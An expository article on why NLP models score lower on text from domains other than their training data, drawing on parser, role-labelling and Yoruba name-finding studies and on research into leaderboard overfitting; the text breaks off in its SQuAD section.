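# Models trained on one kind of text: why scores on matched test sets overstate performance elsewhere

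## What a score on a matched test set certifies

In supervised learning, developers train a system on examples that people have labelled with the right answers. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing concerned with human language, the examples are texts, such as sentences with each word's part of speech marked or reviews marked as favourable or unfavourable. Developers usually take all the examples from one source, such as a newspaper's archive. They hold some back during training and report how well the finished system does on those.

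A system's score on a matched test set tends to be higher than its score on text from elsewhere. In *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, Plank (2016) trained a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, on Wall Street Journal articles. The tagger was right on 97.9% of words in other Journal articles, 92.2% in emails and 67.2% in a sample of tweets. Researchers disagree about what such a gap means, including how much the score on matched text could have guaranteed.

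### Domains and genres

A domain is a body of text with a common source, topic, style or medium. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) defines it formally as a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, which describes how often each kind of text occurs and which labels go with it. The source domain is where the labelled training data came from, and the target domain is where people want to use the system. A matched test set consists of held-out examples from the source domain. A system's score on this set is its in-domain score, and its score on text from any other domain is an out-of-domain score.

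Genre is a narrower idea, a kind of text such as newswire, fiction or product reviews. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2024) separates genre, the communicative purpose of a text, from topic, its subject matter. A match report and a coaching textbook can share a topic but differ in genre.

The genre of a text can be hard to identify. Barrett and colleagues hired 12 people to name the genre of about 9,100 English sentences from 11 genres, with three people judging each sentence. The majority answer matched the actual source for 68% of single sentences and 81% of five-sentence passages. All three judges labeled "Is that all that's left?", a line from a work of fiction, as conversation.

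A source name like "Twitter" or "news" is only a rough guide to the distribution of text a system will process. When Plank tried the same tagger on a second sample of tweets, it scored 92.3%, about as well as on emails. In the low-scoring sample, about half the words did not appear in the training articles.

### The competition format

Much of the field's measured progress comes from contests and leaderboards that follow one pattern.

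1. The organisers gather one corpus, meaning a collection of texts, and have people label it.
2. They shuffle it and split it at random. Entrants get the training part with its labels. A development part serves for comparing versions of a system and choosing settings. The organisers keep the labels of the test part to themselves.
3. Entrants run their systems on the test texts and send in the predictions.
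4. The organisers compare the predictions with the hidden labels, compute one number for each entry and rank the entries by it.

The score is often accuracy, the share of items a system gets right. For systems that find things in a text, such as names of people, the usual score is F1. It is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ (the share of the system's answers that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of the right answers that it finds), so $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. A system that marks 80 names in a text containing 100, and gets 60 of them right, has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of about 67%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a system cannot score well by marking only the one or two names it is surest of.

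Kaggle, a company that has hosted such contests since 2010, refines the setup by dividing the test set into a public and a private part, shuffled together so that entrants cannot tell which item belongs to which. It scores every submission on both parts but shows only the public score while the contest runs. At the end it releases the private scores, which decide the winner (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*). In one contest that Blum and Hardt (2015) reanalysed in *The Ladder*, 3,600 of the 12,000 test items were public and 8,400 private, and entrants made 1,830 submissions.

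The private part of the test set guards against adaptive overfitting. Someone who tries hundreds of versions and keeps the one with the best public score is selecting partly for luck on the public items. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle-physics contest in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth. Most contests show smaller gaps between public and private results. Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, put the average difference between an entrant's public and private scores at 5–10% of the range of public scores.

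However, the private items normally come from the same pool as the rest of the data. According to *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), organisers usually split all the available data into a training set, a public leaderboard set and a final scoring set. The winner's score is therefore still an in-domain score.

### Why the labelled text is so often news

Most tasks lack the obvious remedy, a labelled sample of every kind of text to train and test on, partly because labelling is slow. A group at the University of Pennsylvania built the Penn Treebank between 1989 and 1996. A treebank is a corpus in which every sentence is labelled with an analysis of its grammar. Taylor, Marcus and Santorini report in *The Penn Treebank* that in those eight years the group labelled about 7 million words with parts of speech and 3 million with a simple grammatical analysis.

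Annotation was slow even when software produced a first draft for people to correct. In one test, annotators with graduate training in linguistics needed 20 minutes per 1,000 words to correct automatic part-of-speech tags, and 44 minutes to tag the words from scratch. Correcting the grammatical analysis took longer. After three or four months of practice, the slower annotators managed about 750 words an hour, and at that rate a million words takes more than 1,300 hours. Even labeling only genre and topic cost Barrett and colleagues about €13,000, for 12 annotators working 32 hours each at €34.21 an hour.

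Because labour is this expensive, projects start from text that is easy to get in bulk, such as news. A news agency can license years of edited, machine-readable prose in one agreement, whereas a comparable collection of private emails has thousands of authors with a claim to privacy. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz report that 3.07 million of the 4.89 million words tagged in the first phase of the Penn Treebank were Dow Jones newswire. Similarly, Xue, Chiou and Palmer report that the first instalment of the Penn Chinese Treebank was 100,000 words from the news agency Xinhua.

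Wall Street Journal text became the standard benchmark for tagging, parsing and several other tasks, but supply does not fully explain why. The grammatically analysed part of the early Penn Treebank contained slightly more text from the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American English from many genres, than from newswire (1.17 million words against 1.06 million). Plank attributes the standing of newswire mostly to historical coincidence and the availability of resources. In her survey of a multilingual treebank collection, 32 of 39 languages had news text, and seven of those had nothing else.

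Annotators cannot simply fill in the gaps, since they would have to cover every genre in every language, and ways of writing keep changing. Collections that cover unusual genres are small. *GENTLE* (2023) adds eight such genres to an existing English test set, with 2,000 to 2,500 words and punctuation marks in each, which is enough for testing but hardly for training. Adding more text of other kinds may not help. *Correction as Annotation* (2026), on a grammatical parser for medieval Latin documents, concludes that annotating those documents by hand gave the parser something that no amount of other Latin could have.

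### What the held-out score guarantees

Within its own domain, a held-out score is a good measurement. If a system has accuracy $p$ on $n$ test items, the usual 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 items and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 0.003 and the confidence interval is plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) note in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that the margin for a test set of that size is at most about one point, whatever the accuracy. With 1,000 items at 90%, the interval widens to plus or minus 1.9 points.

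The formula assumes that the test items are independent draws, that nobody used them to choose the system, and that the text to which the estimate is applied comes from the same distribution. Sentences from the same article are not quite independent, so the true interval is often somewhat wider. A margin of 0.6 points around 90% on newspaper articles puts no limit on the accuracy on emails, which could be 89% or 60%. Enlarging the newspaper test set to a million items would shrink the margin to less than a tenth of a point but would not reduce the uncertainty about emails.

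### Splitting a fall in score into its parts

Recht and colleagues split the difference between an old and a new test score into three parts. They wrote the identity for error rates in image recognition, and Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) applied it to question answering in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. Let $S$ be the old test set and $D$ the domain it came from, let $S'$ and $D'$ be the new test set and its domain, and let $A$ be the accuracy of one fixed system. Then

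$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling gap}}.$$

The middle terms cancel, so the equation always holds. The adaptivity gap is how much repeated use of the old test set has inflated the system's score, plus some sampling error in that set. The distribution gap is the real difference in accuracy between the two domains. The sampling gap, which Recht and colleagues call the generalization gap, is the sampling error in the new test set.

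Suppose developers train a classifier on newspaper text to judge whether a sentence is favourable, then test it on 2,000 sentences from product reviews.

| Text | Accuracy | Can the developers observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Old test set, newspaper | 92.0% | Yes |
| All newspaper text | 91.2% | No |
| All product reviews | 83.0% | No |
| New test set, reviews | 82.4% | Yes |

The developers see a fall of 9.6 points, made up of an adaptivity gap of 0.8, a distribution gap of 8.2 and a sampling gap of 0.6. One system's two scores are enough to rule out chance as the main cause, since the 95% interval for 2,000 items at this accuracy is about plus or minus 1.7 points, but they are not enough to separate adaptivity from a change of domain.

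Suppose they had also kept a private newspaper test set and scored the classifier on it once, getting 91.0%. Nobody tuned anything on those items, so this score differs from the true 91.2% only by chance. Reporting it in place of 92.0% removes the adaptivity gap. The fall to the reviews is then 8.6 points, which still includes the full distribution gap of 8.2. Roelofs and colleagues use private scores to estimate adaptive overfitting and explicitly leave distribution shift outside the scope of their study.

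The protection also depends on how the organisers draw and use the private part. Bönisch and Losaria describe a Kaggle contest on forecasting Walmart sales in which the private scores came from a later period than the public ones. Many teams had multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 to follow an upward trend. The trend broke in June 2016, and some teams from the public top 100 dropped sharply. The private set was not a random half of the same data, so it also exposed a distribution gap. Reusing a private set weakens the protection. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract puzzles, whose organisers had by 2024 reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Each reported score leaks a little information about the hidden answers, and after enough leaks the answers are no longer effectively hidden.

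### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution gap can arise in several ways, because a joint distribution has more than one part that can change.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. For example, "gonna" and "lol" are far more common in text messages than in newspaper articles. An annotator would tag these words the same way in both, but a tagger trained on newspaper articles will have had few or no examples of them.

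Label shift is a change in how common each class is, $P(Y)$, while the distribution of texts within each class stays the same. It can raise a score as well as lower it. For example, a program that catches 90% of the complaints in a company's mail and wrongly flags 2% of other messages has an F1 of about 79% when 5% of messages are complaints. If complaints rise to 40% of the mail after a product recall, F1 rises to about 93%, although the program has not changed.

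Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, which means the same input should get a different label in a different domain. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a thriller's plot but a complaint about a car's steering. Differences between annotation guidelines have the same effect. If one corpus labels "the White House" as a place and another labels it as an organisation, a system trained on the first will lose points on the second for answers that are correct under the first corpus's guidelines. Concept shift can't be reliably detected from unlabelled text, because the words can look the same in both domains.

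Real changes of domain usually combine all of these. Going from news to tweets, for example, brings new vocabulary, a different balance of classes and some words used in new senses, and the out-of-domain score measures only their combined effect.

### Three views of the gap

Plank's criticism of newswire benchmarks implies that a matched score measures how well a system fits one corpus and poorly predicts how it will do on other text. But Roelofs and colleagues found that systems that improve on a competition's public test items generally improve on unseen ones too, which is evidence that competitions track real progress. Calderon and colleagues argue that the new text is often harder, so they measure the fall in performance both from the system's own in-domain score (the source drop) and from the score of a system trained on the target domain (the target drop).

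## The case that benchmark scores do not carry over: parsers trained on the Wall Street Journal

Parsing is the longest-studied example behind Plank's criticism. From the early 1990s, most researchers who built English parsers trained them on Wall Street Journal articles from 1989 and tested them on other Journal articles from the same year. Scores rose steadily. Once annotators had analysed enough text from other sources, researchers could check how much of that accuracy carried over to it.

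### What parsers and role labellers do

A parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Given "The company sold its mill in March", it groups "its mill" into a noun phrase and "in March" into a prepositional phrase, then joins both to "sold" to make a verb phrase. The result is a tree of nested phrases. Many sentences allow more than one tree. In "The company sold its mill in Maine", the last phrase probably describes the mill, not the sale. Statistical parsers choose between trees using frequencies from a treebank. The usual score is F1 over phrases. A phrase counts as correct if its first word, last word and label all match the human annotation.

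A semantic role labeller identifies who did what to whom. For each verb, it finds the arguments, which are the phrases involved in the event, and labels their roles. In the first example, "The company" is the seller, "its mill" is the thing sold and "in March" is the time. Most role labellers of the 2000s took a parser's tree as input and learned from PropBank, a set of role labels that annotators added to the Journal part of the Penn Treebank.

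### Gildea's test on the Brown Corpus

Gildea's *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance* (2001) compared the Journal with the Brown Corpus. The grammatically annotated part of Brown is mostly fiction but also includes popular non-fiction, memoirs and humour. The F1 scores below are for sentences of up to 40 words.

| Training text | Test text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | Journal | 86.4 |
| Journal | Brown | 80.6 |
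| Brown | Brown | 84.0 |
| Journal and Brown | Brown | 84.3 |

The Journal-trained parser scored 5.8 points lower when tested on Brown. Training on Brown instead, with about half as many sentences, recovered 3.4 of those points. The other 2.4 may reflect harder text. Adding the whole Journal training set, some 40,000 labelled sentences, to Brown's raised the score by only 0.3 points, so the news text helped very little once the parser had a moderate amount of Brown text.

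Other parsers' scores fell by similar amounts. *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2006) reports that one parser's score fell from 87.0 on the Journal to 81.1 on Brown, and that the widely used Charniak parser's score fell from 89.7 to 82.9.

Gildea also removed the parser's counts of word pairs, such as how often "shares" was the object of "sold" in the training articles. The pairs had added less than one point on Journal text and nothing on Brown, according to the summary by Briscoe and Carroll (2006) in *Evaluating the Accuracy of an Unlexicalized Statistical Parser on the PARC DepBank*. Leading parsers of the time kept such counts, and researchers had expected them to settle ambiguities that grammar alone could not, like the one about the mill in Maine.

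This matters because developers use benchmarks to decide what to keep. Someone who tested the parser with and without word pairs on Journal text would have seen a small, real gain and kept the pairs, even though they helped only on Journal text. If a field adopts dozens of small improvements on evidence from the same few articles, its benchmark score can climb by several points while its systems get no better at parsing anything else. Gildea showed this for only one component, worth under a point, and most of the parser's accuracy did carry over to Brown, so his results don't justify concluding that most progress in parsing was limited to Journal text.

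Briscoe and Carroll applied this lesson by building a parser that ignored statistics about particular words when choosing between trees. They trained it on about 4,000 sentences from a mixed-genre sample of Brown. On 560 Journal sentences it scored an F1 of 79.7 for grammatical relations such as subject and object. A rival parser that used word statistics from the Journal scored about 79 on a roughly comparable set of relations. However, Briscoe and Carroll spent four days adapting their system to the Journal. Most of the rules they added were for quotations, and they switched off some rules for a kind of ellipsis that is rare in the Journal.

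### Nineteen systems at CoNLL-2005

CoNLL, a yearly conference on machine learning for language, also runs a competition. The 2005 task was semantic role labelling, and the organisers added a test on text from outside the Wall Street Journal. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2005 Shared Task* (Carreras and Màrquez, 2005) describes the set-up and the results.

The nineteen teams that entered all trained on the same 39,832 Journal sentences, and the rules of their track barred them from using other data. The organisers scored every system on 2,416 further Journal sentences and on 426 sentences of general fiction from Brown. A system got credit for an argument only if it found exactly the right words and gave them the right role.

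All 19 systems scored lower on the fiction than on the Journal, with F1 falling by 8.1 to 12.7 points and by 10.7 on average. The winner, built by Punyakanok and colleagues, fell from 79.44 to 67.75, which was lower than 18 of the 19 scores on the Journal. Its recall fell more than its precision. It found 77% of the arguments in the Journal sentences but 63% in the fiction, while the share of its answers that were right fell from 82% to 73%.

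Chance and ordinary variation between newspaper articles are far too small to explain the drop in scores on fiction. The fiction test contains 2,177 arguments, which gives a single score a margin of error of roughly two points either way. Scores on the Journal articles that teams used for development were normally only one or two points lower than scores on the Journal test articles.

The top four systems on the Journal were also the top four on the fiction, in the same order, even though their scores fell. However, the gap between first and fourth shrank from about 2.1 points to 0.7, which is too small for a test of this size to rank them with any confidence. Later studies have tested rankings on far more data.

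The organisers also measured the programs that prepared the text for the role labellers. These programs had also been trained on the Journal, and each did worse on the fiction.

| Program | Journal | Brown fiction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagger (accuracy) | 97.36 | 94.73 | −2.63 |
| Finder of simple phrases (F1) | 94.89 | 91.73 | −3.16 |
| Clause finder (F1) | 88.36 | 78.95 | −9.41 |
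| Collins parser (F1) | 85.41 | 82.00 | −3.41 |
| Charniak parser (F1) | 88.25 | 80.84 | −7.41 |
| Winning role labeller (F1) | 79.44 | 67.75 | −11.69 |
| Seven-rule baseline (F1) | 37.14 | 43.30 | +6.16 |

The tagger's drop of 2.63 points means that its share of wrong tags doubled, from 2.64% to 5.27%. Wrong tags can cause further errors in later steps. If the tagger tags a verb as a noun, a parser that relies on the tag may build the wrong phrases around it, and the role labeller may then have no correct phrase to label. Most teams relied on the Charniak parser, which scored nearly three points higher than the Collins parser on the Journal but more than a point lower on the fiction, so a team choosing between the two by Journal score would have picked the worse one for fiction.

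The bottom row of the table shows the baseline, a program with seven hand-written rules and no training. It labelled the first noun phrase before the verb as the agent and the first one after it as the thing acted on, and swapped the two if the verb was passive. The other rules dealt with the verb itself, "not", modal verbs such as "could", and the words "that", "which" and "who". This program scored 6 points higher on the fiction than on the Journal. Huang and Yates (2010), in *Open-Domain Semantic Role Labeling by Modeling Word Spans*, take this as a sign that the fiction was easier and that the trained systems had failed to generalise.

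That reading is plausible but somewhat too strong. The baseline found only a third of the arguments in the fiction, mostly the simple ones its rules describe, and the other two thirds could be harder than their counterparts in the news. The fiction sentences are also shorter, at about 17 words and punctuation marks against 23 in the Journal, so the nearest noun phrase may more often be the right one. Still, the baseline's score shows that the fiction was not harder in every respect. It also shows how much of their advantage the trained systems lost, since the winning system beat the baseline's seven rules by 42 points on the Journal and by 24 on the fiction.

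Carreras and Màrquez concluded that such a labeller's performance in a real application "will be about ten points lower" than its benchmark score. This was a sensible correction to the headline figure, but three sections of one genre of fiction are not enough to establish a number for applications in general. The two researchers attributed most of the drop to errors that build up from one program to the next, and said that features designed too closely around the Journal might also have contributed.

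### Finding arguments and naming roles

Pradhan, Ward and Martin later tested that explanation in *Towards Robust Semantic Role Labeling* (2008) by removing the parser's errors from the comparison. They gave their role labeller hand-corrected trees for both the Journal and Brown, and used the same amount of training text from each corpus, about 14,000 labelled verbs. They scored two steps separately, finding the phrases that are arguments and then naming the role of each one.

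| Training text | Test text | Finding arguments (F1) | Naming roles (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | Journal | 95.3 | 86.1 |
| Journal | Brown | 93.0 | 72.9 |
| Brown | Brown | 95.2 | 80.1 |
| Brown | Journal | 94.3 | 78.3 |

The score for finding arguments fell by only 2.3 points, while the score for naming their roles fell by 13.2. Even a labeller trained on Brown scored only 80.1% on it, so part of the larger drop comes from Brown being harder. But training on the other corpus lowered scores by about 7 points, whether the test text came from Brown or the Wall Street Journal.

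The combined score for both steps fell by 12.4 points between the Journal and Brown even with perfect trees, and by 14.3 with trees from the Charniak parser, so the parser's mistakes explain little of the gap. When Pradhan and colleagues kept a Journal-trained parser and retrained only the role labeller on Brown, the combined score on Brown rose from 59.1 to 69.8. Retraining the parser on Brown as well helped the system find arguments but left the combined score slightly lower, at 68.9. These results count against the organisers' main explanation and support their second one, at least for this system.

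The labeller finds arguments mainly by using the path through the tree from a phrase to the verb, which for a subject is much the same in a novel as in a newspaper. It relies on particular words to name roles, especially the verb and the main word of the phrase. The Journal training text contained the verb for 94% of the cases in the Journal test set and 80% in the Brown test set. For the combination of a verb with the main word of its argument, the figures were 31% and 17%. These combinations are similar to the word pairs that did not help Gildea's parser on Brown.

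Some of the lost words are ones you would expect in a financial newspaper. A program that tags names and numbers found 831 amounts of money and 457 percentages in a sample of the Journal, but only 32 and 5 in a similar sample of Brown. Amounts of money often fill two of PropBank's rarer roles, one of which marks an end point, like "$20" in "the shares rose to $20". The Journal-trained labeller correctly labelled 68% of the arguments with this role in Journal text, but only one of the 20 in the Brown test set. A labeller trained on Brown got 12 of those 20. The sample is tiny, but a labeller that had learned what an end point is should have recognised more than one.

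The drop in score from the Journal to Brown was larger than the differences among Brown's genres. With the full Journal training set and automatic parses, the labeller's combined F1 was 80.0 on the Journal, while on the eight kinds of text in Brown it ranged from 61.1 for memoirs to 67.1 for detective fiction. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Pradhan, Ward and Martin (2007) say that labellers lose about 10 points even on text from another newswire. If so, the systems had learned the patterns of one newspaper more than those of news writing in general. They also warn that many improvements on Journal text may reflect tuning to that corpus. The 2008 article concludes that training and testing on very uniform text "gives a misleading impression of the performance of a system".

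Pradhan and colleagues tried to remedy this by adding labelled fiction to the training data. About 7,500 labelled verbs from one section of Brown raised the score of a Journal-trained labeller from 60.1 to 67.2 on held-out text from that section, and nearly all of the gain came from the first three quarters of those verbs. This works, but people must annotate examples of every new kind of text.

### Self-training on unlabelled news

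McClosky and colleagues argued that parsers were more portable than these results suggested. They raised the Charniak parser's score on Brown from 82.9 in two ways, without training on any labelled text from Brown.

One addition was a reranker, a second model that reorders the parser's 50 most probable trees for a sentence using more than a million finer features. Although the reranker was also trained on the Journal, it raised the Brown score to 85.2, exactly the same score as a reranker trained on Brown. Fine detail learned from one corpus can evidently sometimes help on another.

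The other addition was self-training, in which a parser learns from its own output:

1. Developers train the parser and the reranker on the labelled Journal sentences.
2. They run the parser on a large number of unlabelled sentences, in this case from the Los Angeles Times, and get 50 candidate trees for each.
3. The reranker picks the best candidate for each sentence.
4. The developers add these trees to the Journal training set, as though people had made them, and train the parser again.

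This helps even though nobody corrects the parser's mistakes, because the new sentences contain many words and constructions that are rare or missing in the Journal training set, and the parser and reranker together get much of their structure right. McClosky and colleagues suggest that the extra trees fill gaps in the parser's statistics. With 2.5 million added sentences, the Brown score reached 87.8, against 88.4 for a parser and reranker trained on Brown itself, which reduced the target drop to 0.6 points. On their development data, the first 250,000 sentences gave more than two thirds of the parser's gain.

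This is a serious objection to the claim that Journal-trained parsers had learned only the Journal. The unlabelled text was also news, so the parser's large improvement on fiction did not come from training on more fiction. Apparently much of the original loss in accuracy came from having too few examples, and more newspaper text could supply them.

This reply has limits, however. The Journal score was still a poor forecast, since a parser that scored 89.7 on the Journal scored 82.9 on Brown. Researchers also needed labelled Brown text to find out that self-training had worked. McClosky and colleagues used labelled Brown sentences to choose how much news to add as well, although they say the version tuned for the Journal did about as well. On Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations much further from newspaper prose, the two additions together raised the score only from 74.0 to 77.0.

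Better parsing also improved role labelling only slightly. Pradhan and colleagues' Brown-trained labeller had a combined F1 on Brown of 70.0 with trees from the self-trained parser and 69.8 with trees from the ordinary Journal-trained parser. The missing knowledge in role labelling is about words. Huang and Yates found that 6.1% of the verbs to be analysed in the CoNLL fiction test never appeared in the training articles, compared with only two of more than 5,000 in the Journal test.

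Huang and Yates therefore used unlabelled text differently, training a statistical model on Journal and Brown sentences to sort words into 80 categories according to the words around them. They gave each word's category to the role labeller, so that a verb missing from its training data could share a category with verbs that were common there. They then extended the method to the stretches of words between a verb and a possible argument. The full system made 16% fewer errors on the fiction than the best earlier system, and they reported that it halved the performance gap between the Journal and the fiction. Unlike McClosky and colleagues, they used text from the target domain, though without labels.

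Parsers have improved a great deal since then, on Brown as well as on the Journal. Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*, found that neural parsers generalised about as well as the older kind. Adding language models pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text raised scores everywhere, but the relative gain was no larger on new domains than on the familiar one. The parser in *Investigating Non-local Features for Neural Constituency Parsing* (2021), trained only on the Penn Treebank, averaged an F1 of 89.85 on six test sets from other domains. That is about what the Charniak parser scored in 2006 on the Journal, although the test sets differ.

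Researchers still use Brown to test role labellers. *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (2025), which applies large language models to the task, reports beating the previous best by 0.74 points on Brown and 0.37 on the Journal. It attributes this to strong domain adaptation, but the two gains differ by less than half a point, which is weak evidence for that explanation.

### Yoruba names outside the news

The same pattern appears in other languages and tasks, and with pretrained models. In *YoNER*, Falola, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested programs that find the names of people, places and organisations in Yoruba, a language with more than 50 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria. Nearly all the hand-labelled Yoruba text for this task had come from news. The researchers collected about 5,000 sentences from five other sources, and three native speakers labelled them. They trained nine pretrained models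 on 6,877 labelled news sentences and tested each model on news and on text from the five other sources.

All nine scored at least 84 on news and lower on everything else. The scores of the model with the best average, over five training runs, were:

| Text | F1 after training on news |
|---|---|
| News | 88.0 |
| Wikipedia | 77.9 |
| Bible | 77.2 |
| Radio | 70.5 |
| Blogs | 59.1 |
| Films | 50.7 |

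Some of this spread comes from the test sets. Blogs and films contain the fewest names, and the annotators agreed least on where those names begin and end, which limits how high any program can score. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.30 for films and 0.40 for blogs, against about 0.6 for the other three sources.

To help separate the causes, Falola and colleagues also trained the model on data that included 200 labelled sentences from each of the five new sources. Its score on radio rose to 90.8, higher than the news-trained model had scored on news, and its score on blogs rose to 76.1. The news-trained model had therefore done worse on radio because it had not learned radio Yoruba, not because radio Yoruba was especially hard. On films, the model scored only 53.7 after the same training, three points more than after training on news alone. The film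 data had so few names and such uncertain labels that most of the shortfall there probably has little to do with the choice of training text.

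## The case that competitions measure real progress

Researchers who defend competitions generally accept that scores fall on unfamiliar text. They argue that contests still reward better methods, and that the best-known technical concern, that entrants would gradually fit their systems to the test set, has mostly not come true.

Defenders of competitions point to the field's record. A new method in machine learning usually has to beat the best earlier score on some benchmark, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the field's "iron rule". The paper counts the 2024 Nobel Prize of John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, who used AI to predict the shapes of proteins, as the first for benchmark-driven research. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt grants most of the critics' complaints, including that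 results often fail to carry over to the real world. But benchmarks, he writes, "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Statisticians had advised locking test sets away, but researchers put them online for anyone to use, and the field still advanced. More than 15,000 papers report scores on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes.

### How reuse could inflate a score

Suppose developers fix $k$ systems before seeing any test scores, then score them all on the same $n$ items. The chance that at least one score misses the system's true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

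$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 10,000 test items, the 95% margin of error is 1.4 points for one system, 2.3 points for a thousand and 3.0 points for a million. These margins are wider than the usual confidence interval, but each covers all the systems at once. So a competition can use one test set for a very large number of systems, provided that nobody uses the scores of earlier systems to design later ones.

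Entrants in a contest use earlier scores to choose later submissions, and the guarantee then fails. Suppose a task has two equally common labels and 10,000 test items. An entrant who knows nothing about the task submits 1,000 lists of coin flips, and about half score slightly above 50%. The entrant reverses every answer in the other lists, so that all 1,000 now score slightly above chance, and then submits the majority answer for each item. That entry will score about 60%, although its accuracy on new items is still 50%. The worst-case inflation grows roughly with $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of scores and $n$ is the number of test items. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the guarantee becomes meaningless once $k$ reaches $n$.

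Honest entrants who choose between versions of a model by their public scores risk a milder form of the overfitting that comes from submitting random guesses and keeping those that score well. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues wrote in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that Kaggle's contests gave "clear evidence" of such overfitting. *The Ladder* reports that a deliberate attack quickly made a Kaggle-style leaderboard inaccurate. But in the real contest it reanalysed, the leaderboard's errors were mostly no larger than chance would produce.

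Researchers can check for overfitting by scoring many systems on a new test set and plotting each system's old score on the horizontal axis against its new score on the vertical. If there is no overfitting and the new items come from the same distribution, the points lie near the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. If entrants have been fitting the old test set, the most heavily tuned systems gain on the old set but not on the new one, and the trend flattens. A change in the data can push every point below the diagonal and still leave the points on a steadily rising line. Distinguishing these patterns requires many systems, so the studies below use dozens.

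### ImageNet and Kaggle

Recht and colleagues made such plots for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They built new test sets by repeating the original steps for collecting and labelling the pictures. Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet loss was equal to about five years of progress.

But the trend did not flatten. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% on the old pictures to 72.2% on the new ones, and the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, so the newer model's lead grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Across all the models, the fitted line showed that each extra point on the old pictures went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones for ImageNet, and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that tuning was an unlikely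 explanation for the drop. They conceded that they could not use their plots to rule out one kind of overfitting, in which any amount of tuning to the test set lowers every model's score on new pictures by about the same number of points.

Kaggle's contests are a better test of that possibility, because their public and private items normally come from the same distribution. Roelofs and colleagues analysed 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each, focusing on the 34 scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within two points, and either one was equally likely to be higher. If tuning had made every entry a few points less accurate on the private items, public accuracy would have been higher in almost every contest.

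Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues found a likely cause for each. One, on detecting what surface a robot was on, did not split its items at random. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had very small test sets, with 90 to 209 items in at least one of the two parts.

The ordinary contests also showed some signs of mild overfitting. Public and private scores often differed by more than chance alone would explain, especially among the top tenth of entries, but the effect was small. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, which drew 24,532 submissions, the leading entries did about one point worse on the private items than on the public ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using a test set of at least 10,000 items to protect against overfitting.

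This verdict is much milder than that of Dwork and colleagues, even though Hardt was an author of both papers. The earlier paper cited individual contests and discussions on Kaggle's forums, where entrants often complained that ranks were reshuffled when the private scores came out. But ranks are a poor guide to overfitting, because when hundreds of entries have almost the same public score, tiny random differences are enough to reorder them. The later study is better evidence because it compared scores rather than ranks, across many contests.

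There are several proposed reasons why reuse did so little harm:

- Entrants may effectively ignore small changes in score. The method proposed in *The Ladder* reveals a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, which keeps the worst-case error low even after a huge number of submissions. Researchers who only build on clear improvements are following a similar rule without meaning to.
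- Models tend to make the same mistakes. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), this similarity limits the damage, since a hundred models that agree on nearly every item offer few chances to pick a lucky one.
- Many tasks have more than two classes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that this makes the labels harder to exploit. A random guess among 1,000 classes is almost always wrong, so its score reveals very little.

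None of these is a guarantee, and automated tuning on small datasets can still go wrong. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined runs in which software searched for the best settings of a learning algorithm, and about 40% of them showed some sign of having tuned too far.

### The SQuAD replication

Miller and colleagues ran the equivalent of the ImageNet study on language instead of pictures, using a benchmark that researchers had competed over for almost four years. Most Kaggle contests last only a few months. The benchmark, SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), consists of Wikipedia passages and questions about them, and each answer is a stretch of words in the passage. F1 measures the overlap in words between the system's answer and a human answer. If the human answer is "Robert F. Kennedy" and the system answers "Kennedy", precision is 100%, recall is a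 third and F1 is 50%.

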